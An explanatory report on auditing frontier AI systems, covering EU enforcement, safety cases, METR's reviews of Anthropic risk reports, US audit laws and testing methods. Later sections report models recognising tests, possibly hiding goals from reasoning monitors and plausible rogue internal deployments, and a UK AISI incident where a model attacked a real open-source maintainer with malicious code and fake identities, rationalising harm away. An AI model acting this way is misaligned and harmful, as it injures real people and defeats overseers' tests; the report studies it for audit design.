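The European Commission enforces the AI Act rather than the code, so a company that has not signed the code must show in some other way that it meets its legal duties. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, gain access to a model for testing, require safeguards, have a model withdrawn, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office prefers to start by discussing a company's practices with it in "technical compliance dialogues", and to use its powers when these are not enough.

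The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). ("GPAI" means general-purpose AI.) Companies whose models pose systemic risk were also asked about their additional duties. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, which are a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Companies can still be fined for incomplete or misleading answers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes.

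A reviewer who counts formal reports could miss incidents that matter. OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. This does not establish that OpenAI broke the law, because the act requires companies to report "serious incidents" but does not make entirely clear how serious an incident has to be.

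In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to move on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The signatories objected that the most demanding duties rely on what companies say about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what they say. The enforcement steps reported by then were requests for information.

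### Safety cases and how to attack them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The argument is laid out as a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and the evidence for each at the bottom. The company's justification in its report to the AI Office serves a similar purpose.

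*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make for the safety of an advanced AI system into four groups. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, a developer might instead rely on the judgment of AI advisers that have proved credible. Each argument needs different evidence. If a model fails a test of dangerous capabilities, the result may support a claim of inability, but a reviewer learns little from it about whether the model is trustworthy.

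A reviewer might first look for hazards that the safety case leaves out. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it was riddled with errors and had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so the people who wrote the case treated it largely as paperwork.

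Weak inferences are harder to spot because every piece of evidence may be accurate. Suppose a developer has three safeguards against sabotage by its own model, and each misses 10% of attempts. If the misses are independent, the share of attempts that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000. But suppose that all three safeguards work by reading the model's written reasoning, and that in 2% of attempts the model writes nothing suspicious. Then at least one attempt in 50 gets through, 20 times the developer's estimate, although each safeguard still misses only 10%. A reviewer should ask what could make several safeguards fail together.

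Evidence can also fail to match the claim. If the CV vendor claims that its product treats applicants fairly but tests it only on tidy, invented CVs, the results may not hold for real ones. Results from last year's version may not hold for the current one, and a test of the model alone may not support a claim about the whole product. A reviewer can find such gaps by writing the claim and the test conditions side by side.

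### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report that came close to a safety case. Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very low "sabotage risk", meaning the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered nine routes to such a catastrophe, such as a model corrupting the training data of its successors. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

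METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows what an outsider can learn from non-public evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, received the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team and samples of test data, and questioned Anthropic staff. It judged Anthropic's redactions to the public version reasonable, which gave readers some assurance that the cuts did not hide a weak argument.

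METR's most useful tool may have been a checklist of assumptions that it asked Anthropic to confirm. One was about whether training had discouraged the model from writing down bad intentions, since such training might stop the model from writing about them without removing them. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had read only the finished report could not have prompted that correction.

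METR agreed that the risk was very low but still had three significant objections to the final version:

- The model might hide misaligned goals without having to reason about them in writing, so monitors that read its reasoning could miss them.
- The model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests and behaved better than usual.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, especially interference with safety research and training data.

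METR also had smaller objections to Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic cited the model's vulnerability to manipulative prompts as a sign that it was unreliable at complex tasks, but METR replied that the two have little to do with each other. Anthropic had also run trials in which auditors found a flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR considered that flaw so common and easy to trigger that finding it was little evidence that auditors would catch a rare or subtle one.

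The final version of the review listed three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft. METR also added new issues between the two versions, so the difference does not show how many were fixed. METR was able to interview only one employee to check the checklist answers, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into each model. A non-disclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to read the review before publication, but Anthropic made no changes. The review appeared five months after Opus 4 went on sale, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model.

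For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed a report from February and a revised version from March. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis. It mainly disputed the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment tests, pointing to some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed and suspecting that they had missed more like it. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is relevant evidence, but a reviewer working before release would not have it. As with the Nimrod, a record without accidents is also weak evidence about rare dangers.

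A later Anthropic report covered the risk that AI models would automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises Anthropic's use of survey evidence, because METR's own research had shown that people have trouble giving well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. It also objects that the argument leaves out the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. No test for full automation would have revealed this missing hazard. The conclusions apply only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they do not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model.

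METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for risks from the AI agents they use internally. A reviewer with access to several developers can notice when one has listed a risk that another has overlooked.

METR judged the quality of an argument without a fixed standard for how much risk is acceptable, so these reviews are not audits in the strict sense. Companies also do not always commission them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

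### Scores for published safety frameworks

Few outsiders get access like METR's, so several groups score what companies publish, mainly their safety frameworks. In these documents, developers explain how they will recognise and manage catastrophic risks. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies on how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) sets out a more detailed method, with criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, has a broader index that also covers current harms, governance and openness. A panel of experts assigns the grades.

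| Scoring | Companies | Criteria | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, July 2025 | Five leading developers | Four areas of risk management | 18% to 35% |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | 8 | 35 indicators in six areas | D− to C+ |
| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | 12 | 65 criteria in four areas | 8% to 35% |

Anthropic scored highest in the SaferAI ratings and the Future of Life Institute's index. The scores depend partly on how strict the criteria are, so the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found are more informative than the percentages. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate, stated which capabilities would make it pause development, or described a systematic search for unknown risks. These gaps affect both risk identification and risk acceptance. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best existing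 practice on every criterion would score 52%. Companies could therefore improve considerably by copying competitors, but nearly half of the possible points depend on practices that no company had fully documented.

The two sets of percentages do not independently confirm each other, since Stelling and her co-authors work with SaferAI and use a similar approach. The Future of Life Institute's results are more independent, though its panel drew on many of the same public documents. The institute also sent companies a questionnaire, but not all of them answered.

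Scoring lets readers compare companies on the same questions and notice when one of them weakens a promise. In July 2025, for example, Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower with SaferAI than they had the previous October. But scoring cannot establish whether staff follow the framework. A company with a short public document will score badly even if its private procedures are careful, and a well-written document may earn a good score even if staff are careless. An average can also hide a serious gap, since a company that meets 64 of 65 criteria could still be dangerous if the one it misses concerns theft of its model. And once companies know the criteria, they can add the right sentences without changing their work. A reviewer can use a low score to decide what to ask for, but has to see internal evidence before concluding whether a company manages its risks well.

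### Audit duties in the United States

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026. California and New York already had laws on transparency and safety reporting by these developers, but the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) found no equivalent audit requirement in either state's law. Lawmakers in California and Virginia have since focused on who may act as an auditor, according to the advocacy group Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026).

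| Place | Measure | Status | Provision on audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | Large frontier developers must have a yearly outside audit |
| California | SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted in 2026 | The state develops standards for auditors and registers them |
| Virginia | HB 797 | Enacted in 2026 | A state commission studies how to license auditors |
| US Congress | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill | The largest AI companies would need independent audits |

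The Illinois duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The engrossed Senate text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties to write, publish and follow a safety framework and to report on new models. The auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority, and describe any material departures from the requirements. The law concerns catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

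Several provisions address weaknesses that critics see in voluntary audits. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI, the auditor and developer must have no financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

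Under this text, however, an auditor does not have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, though it must explain how. It could therefore pass the audit by following a weak framework exactly. To challenge the thresholds, an auditor would have to make the kind of argument that METR made about Anthropic's reports, which the law does not clearly require. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but specialised standards for frontier AI are still under development in places such as California.

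The bipartisan federal FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI companies to submit their language models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports parts of the act and describes this as the company's first support for a federal audit mandate. Lawmakers will have trouble specifying what auditors should measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise.

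The Illinois text also lets developers meet its audit requirement by complying with a federal law that the state's emergency management agency has approved as substantially equivalent. To qualify, the federal law would have to require outside audits of a developer's incident reporting and its assessment of catastrophic risks.

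## Tests run on the AI system

Tests give an auditor direct evidence of whether an AI system's safeguards work and of what the system can do if they fail. For example, a developer's files may show that a manager approved a filter against requests for help with cyberattacks, but to learn whether the filter works, an auditor has to send such requests and look at the answers.

### Kinds of test and the claims they support

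A capability test measures the most a system can do. For example, an auditor might give a model a practice computer network to break into and count the stages it completes. Companies use these tests to support claims such as "this model cannot carry out a cyberattack by itself". A success refutes that claim. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a 2024 paper, calls a demonstrated capability a "lower bound", because the system can do at least that much. A failure is weaker evidence, since the tester may have written poor instructions or allowed too little time. Results also apply only to similar tasks. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions should do about as well on other questions from the same set, but a real attack may be very different.

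*Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about release and safeguards to risk thresholds, and use evaluations to judge whether a model has reached them.

A propensity test measures what a system tends to do when it has a choice. For example, the tester might give an AI agent a task with a forbidden shortcut and count how often the agent takes it. A low count supports the claim that the agent stays within its instructions, but only in situations like those tested, because an agent that ignores the shortcut in easy tasks may take it when it can't complete the task any other way.

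In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people act as attackers and change their approach after each failure. Brundage and colleagues compare it with penetration testing, in which companies hire experts to break into their computers. These experts combine several small weaknesses instead of working through a checklist. One successful attack disproves a claim that nobody can get past a safeguard. If every attack fails, the auditor can conclude only that people with that much skill, time and access found no way through, so the report should describe the team and its working conditions.

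An auditor can also re-run a sample of the company's own tests to check that the company reported its results accurately. The industry body Frontier Model Forum (2025) uses "confirmation" for the wider job of checking how a developer did its assessments and whether they support its conclusions, and distinguishes this from assessments that apply independent methods. The distinction matters because a re-run repeats any flaw in the test itself, such as the CV vendor's reliance on tidy, invented CVs.

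A small sample can also miss errors. Suppose a company reports 120 tests and six of the results are wrong. An auditor who re-runs 12 at random will miss all six about 52% of the time. It makes sense to re-run the tests that mattered most to the release decision as well as a random selection.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, as a customer can. This is enough to show that a failure exists. Outsiders can also use it to test a public service without the company's help. But an auditor who sees a system refuse a request can't tell whether the model lacks the ability, was trained to refuse, or is behind a separate filter. The difference matters if someone could steal the model without the filter.

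Grey-box access adds some non-public material, such as the model's written reasoning, internal documents or a version with fewer safeguards. The auditor can then test the model and its filters separately. Written reasoning can also show why a model behaved well. It is more reassuring if a model stops because an action would harm someone than because it couldn't get a password. However, the written reasoning may be incomplete or misleading.

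With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's weights and internal activity, and can often retrain the model, which helps test claims that it can't do something. If a little extra training makes a model good at a dangerous task, its earlier failures were weak evidence of what a determined thief could do with it. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover hidden risks. However, nobody can yet read a large model's internal activity well enough to prove that it is safe. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates frontier models, stresses that agents choose their own strategies, which makes their behaviour harder to predict or verify.

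Attackers already target evaluators, which makes it riskier to give evaluators deeper access. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### How many trials rule out a rare failure

The sampling formula for control tests, (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, also applies to *N* independent trials of an AI system with a failure rate of *p*. For small *p* it is close to *e*<sup>−*pN*</sup>, which falls to about 5% when *pN* = 3. An auditor who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that

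*p* < 3/*N*, approximately.

If 300 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million trials. That may be affordable for short questions, which would cost $30,000 at one cent each, but long tasks that cost $10 each to run would cost $30 million. Rates this low still matter for a popular product, because a service that handles 100 million requests a day would fail 100 times a day at that rate.

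The trials also have to be independent. An auditor who runs 100 scenarios ten times each has 1,000 results, but if runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way, those results may provide little more information than 100 independent ones.

A failure-rate bound from random testing doesn't hold against an adversary who adapts. Suppose one phrasing in ten million gets past a filter. Three million random requests would probably all miss it, and the auditor would correctly report a failure rate below one in a million for random requests. But an attacker who finds the phrasing can use it every time and share it with others, so the failure rate for attackers could approach 100%. Auditors therefore need red-teaming to support a claim about deliberate misuse, however many ordinary trials they run.

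### Third-party testing in 2025 and 2026

Brundage and colleagues surveyed third-party assessment of frontier AI as of December 2025 on seven dimensions. Most evaluators had only black-box access, tested a model once and paid little attention to the company that developed it. Exceptions included METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, which they count among the first audits to reach the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels.

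Some evaluators got much better access in 2026. For its Frontier Risk Report on four developers, METR had access to the developers' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. An evaluator with access only to public products would have had trouble reaching any conclusion about this.

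In September Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. It also announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

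| Dimension | December 2025 | Developments in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse; some companies did not name their evaluators | METR to publish its risk assessments of Anthropic |
| Access | Mostly black-box | METR used internal models at four companies |
| Rigour | Varied widely; few published accounts of the threats in view | More detailed studies, including replays of a real incident |
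| Standardisation | Confidential contracts, each with its own terms | Still no agreed standard for embedded evaluators |
| Continuity | One-off snapshots | Embedded evaluators can follow a model during training |
| Scope | Mostly models, seldom company practices | Embedded evaluators can also examine how a company operates |
| Scale and independence | Voluntary, at a few developers, and dependent on their goodwill | More money, but access still depends largely on company consent |

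### Anthropic's terms for evaluators

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. It expects evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to be independent, meaning that they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

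The law professor Evelyn Aswad questioned whether this approach will create meaningful oversight (Aswad, 2026, *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*). One difficulty is redaction. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September, he reserved the company's right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from their reports, but ruled out removing findings merely because they were unfavourable. The lawyer Lilian Edwards told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that redactions would still be "a political and commercial question". An evaluator could reduce this problem by stating publicly whether the redactions affected its conclusions, as METR did in its earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports.

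Edwards also feared "cultural capture", in which evaluators who share an office with employees gradually adopt their outlook. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited about 30 AI companies, agreed that friendships make criticism harder. But he also told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents are little use without someone to explain them. Embedding evaluators gives them that access but also creates the risk of capture. Rotating the evaluators, or having a second team outside the company review their findings, might help.

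Money could compromise independence too. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, which could make it easier for METR to stop working with a company that restricts its work. Accenture's independence is harder to judge from outside because it is both an evaluator and Anthropic's partner in a large investment.

### Whether companies respond to findings

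Better tests reduce risk only if someone acts on the results. Stephen Casper and three co-authors searched for public evidence of such action in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, containing 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of these findings, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to what might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

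The researchers judged 179 findings to involve significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

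The 86% figure counts a company as not having responded even if it fixed the fault quietly or without crediting the evaluator. Outsiders can't tell a quiet fix from no fix. Casper and his co-authors recommend formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, like those in food safety and aviation. An audit contract could require the company to answer each serious finding in writing by a set date and let the auditor repeat the test afterwards.

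### Tested versions and deployed versions

An auditor can easily test one version of a system and give an opinion on another. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, an outside team that later became METR tested earlier versions of the model. According to a passage reproduced in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the team would have to test the final version and do its own additional training on it before anyone could reliably judge the launched model's dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, later considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available sooner than the finished product. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* treats the question of when a proxy is "sufficiently similar" to the finished product as an open scientific one.

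The system tested can differ from the one in use even when the model is the same. Evaluators often switch off filters to see what a model can do without them. The results are relevant to theft of the model, internal use and attackers who get round the filters, but they may overstate the risk from an ordinary customer. Tests with every filter on may understate the risk from internal use if the company's staff have a version without them. An auditor should record the exact version, instructions, tools and safeguards tested, and compare them with those in each setting where people use the system.

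### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model can recognise a test and still behave normally, so an auditor also has to find out whether recognising the test changes its behaviour.

In November 2026 Anthropic published figures on test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test appeared to have shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed,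 or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount a good test result.

An auditor can measure how cues affect a model's answers by changing the cues and keeping the task the same. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, varied the identity of the person asking. As Krywko reports, the effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to people they identified as employees of AI labs. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had identified the person, but newer models' reasoning did not, so an auditor who reads only the reasoning could miss the effect. An embedded evaluator who tests from a company account may be giving the model this kind of cue.

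Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it does not appear to detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't let an auditor anticipate new problems. Auditors can combine these samples with invented scenarios, using the samples to check whether test results hold in real use and the scenarios to cover situations that have not yet arisen.

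### The AI Security Institute's test incident

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a test of hacking ability in which models took unauthorised actions against real people. The models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

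AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability, so the model had not escaped from its test environment. In some runs, the instructions wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the rules, but Mythos 5 also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It noticed the incident because its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic.

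Mythos 5 exceeded the permitted scope in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Auditors should not use this 21% rate to estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the filters were off and the task was unusually hard. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

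### What the replays showed

AISI then replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. During long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary that the model continues from. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue, and separately asked it whether an attack would harm a real person or fall outside the permitted scope.

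After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it did so in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question, and was clear in only three models when they were asked just whether the maintainer was real.

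An auditor therefore can't establish how a model will behave by asking it, just as inquiry alone doesn't prove that staff follow a control. Reading the model's reasoning helps, but it also has limits. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with attacks contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 often justified itself with poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, which many real programmers also use. A monitor that looks for stated bad intentions could miss an attack that the model has explained away.

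To find out whether the problem went beyond one incident, the researchers built 100 other simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models through them several times. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason models gave for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
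| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, so it might attack if the task were easier or the model more capable. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of scope, which is more reassuring. But the newer Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from this suspicion.

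For Opus 5.5, the 3/*N* rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate from 300 clean runs. The runs were three repeats of 100 scenarios, so the true bound could be closer to 3%. Both figures apply only to similar exercises, and only if the model would behave the same way in situations that did not look like tests.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% might instead overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated. The researchers still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. In the original incident, Mythos 5 had called real people simulated, and OpenAI has found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use. A model could therefore hurt real people even when it says that nothing is real.

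### Changes to audit design

UK AISI's experience suggests that an auditor should plan for the test itself to go wrong. The institute now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Tight restrictions can make a test less realistic, so the auditor should report which ones they imposed.

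The incident also strengthens the case for grey-box access. AISI's researchers could read the models' full written reasoning and considered it crucial to understanding what had happened. They shared findings with Anthropic and arranged for METR to review the incident independently, which matters because AISI was investigating its own test and Anthropic its own model.

Finally, auditors need complete records of earlier tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four cases of unauthorised access. That search had left out some transcripts with internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth case among them while preparing files for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment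 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An auditor with access only to the first set could not have found the fourth case, however well they sampled it.

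## Measuring effects on people outside the organisation

In an impact-level audit, the auditor examines what happens to the people an AI system affects, and the audited organisation may not have the evidence needed. The CV vendor knows what score each applicant received, and each employer knows whom it interviewed. But they may not know an applicant's race, or whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well.

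"Harm to applicants" is too vague to measure, so the auditor needs a narrower claim. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) proposes a four-step method for social media platforms. First, the auditor studies the platform and decides whom to involve, including representatives of the people affected. Second, the auditor writes scenarios that name an affected person, a harm, the part of the system involved and the wider effect. In one of the paper's examples, a young adult in a personal crisis sees a timeline full of posts about self-harm. Third, the auditor chooses and carries out a measurement. Fourth, the auditor reports the results in enough detail for others to repeat the work.

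A scenario for the CV product might be that applicants who took a year off to care for a relative get lower scores and therefore fewer interviews. Auditors can test this in several ways, which differ in how much of any effect they let auditors attribute to the product.

### Outcome data and paired tests

Outcome data record what happened to real applicants. They can show the size of a gap between groups, but not what caused it. If fewer women than men reach an interview, the product may have caused the gap, or the employer's advertisements may have attracted different kinds of applicants.

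An auditor can estimate the product's effect by comparing changes over time at employers that use it and employers that don't yet. Suppose five of the ten employers start using the product in January and the other five wait until July. By June, the gap between men and women has grown by six percentage points at the first five and by one point at the others. The auditor can attribute about five points to the product, but only if the gap would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

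In a paired test, the auditor submits two applications that match in everything except one feature. Suppose an auditor sends 500 pairs of CVs directly to the product, and one CV in each pair shows a career break. In 460 pairs, both CVs get the same result. In 30 pairs, only the CV without a break advances, and in 10, only the CV with a break does. If breaks made no difference, those 40 pairs should divide about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance about once in 450 such tests, so the auditor has strong evidence that the product penalises career breaks.

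This result applies to CVs like the invented ones and does not show how many real applicants lost an interview. The auditor could also submit the pairs through an employer's website, which would be closer to what applicants go through. But this would test the product and the recruiters together, so the auditor could not tell which caused any difference in outcomes.

On social media, auditors can run similar experiments with scripted accounts, which software operates according to a plan. One account might watch every dieting video to the end while an otherwise identical account skips them. If the auditor runs enough copies of each to allow for chance, any consistent difference in later recommendations comes from what the accounts watched. Auditors can also use scripted accounts to disprove a platform's explanations, because they know everything the accounts have done. Research cited in *Beyond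 the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) found that TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. But scripts do not behave quite like people, so these accounts cannot show what ordinary users see.

### Donated data, interviews and incident reports

Volunteers can show auditors what real users see by installing a browser extension that records their activity, or by requesting their data from the company and passing it on. For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), the Mozilla Foundation asked volunteers to report videos they wished they had not watched. YouTube had recommended 71% of the videos they reported.

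That figure isn't very informative by itself, because a YouTube executive had said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of viewing time. Mozilla also found that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for. This comparison is more informative, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the recommendation system, since people who search have a better idea of what they will get. People who volunteer for a study of regrets may also differ from other users.

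Interviews can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. For example, an applicant might explain that she gave up because the online form did not work with her screen reader. She would not appear in the vendor's data. A few interviews are enough to show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. Applicants also rarely know why an employer rejected them, so they usually can't say whether the product was responsible.

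Incident reports and complaints can alert an auditor to a serious case, and the auditor may then be able to find its cause in the logs. However, the auditor can't calculate a rate of harm without knowing how many similar cases went unreported. A rise in complaints could mean that the product has got worse, but it could also result from an improved complaint form.

### New York City's impact ratio

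The yearly bias audits that New York City's Local Law 144 has required since July 2023 are an analysis of outcome data. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who move forward, and its impact ratio is

selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

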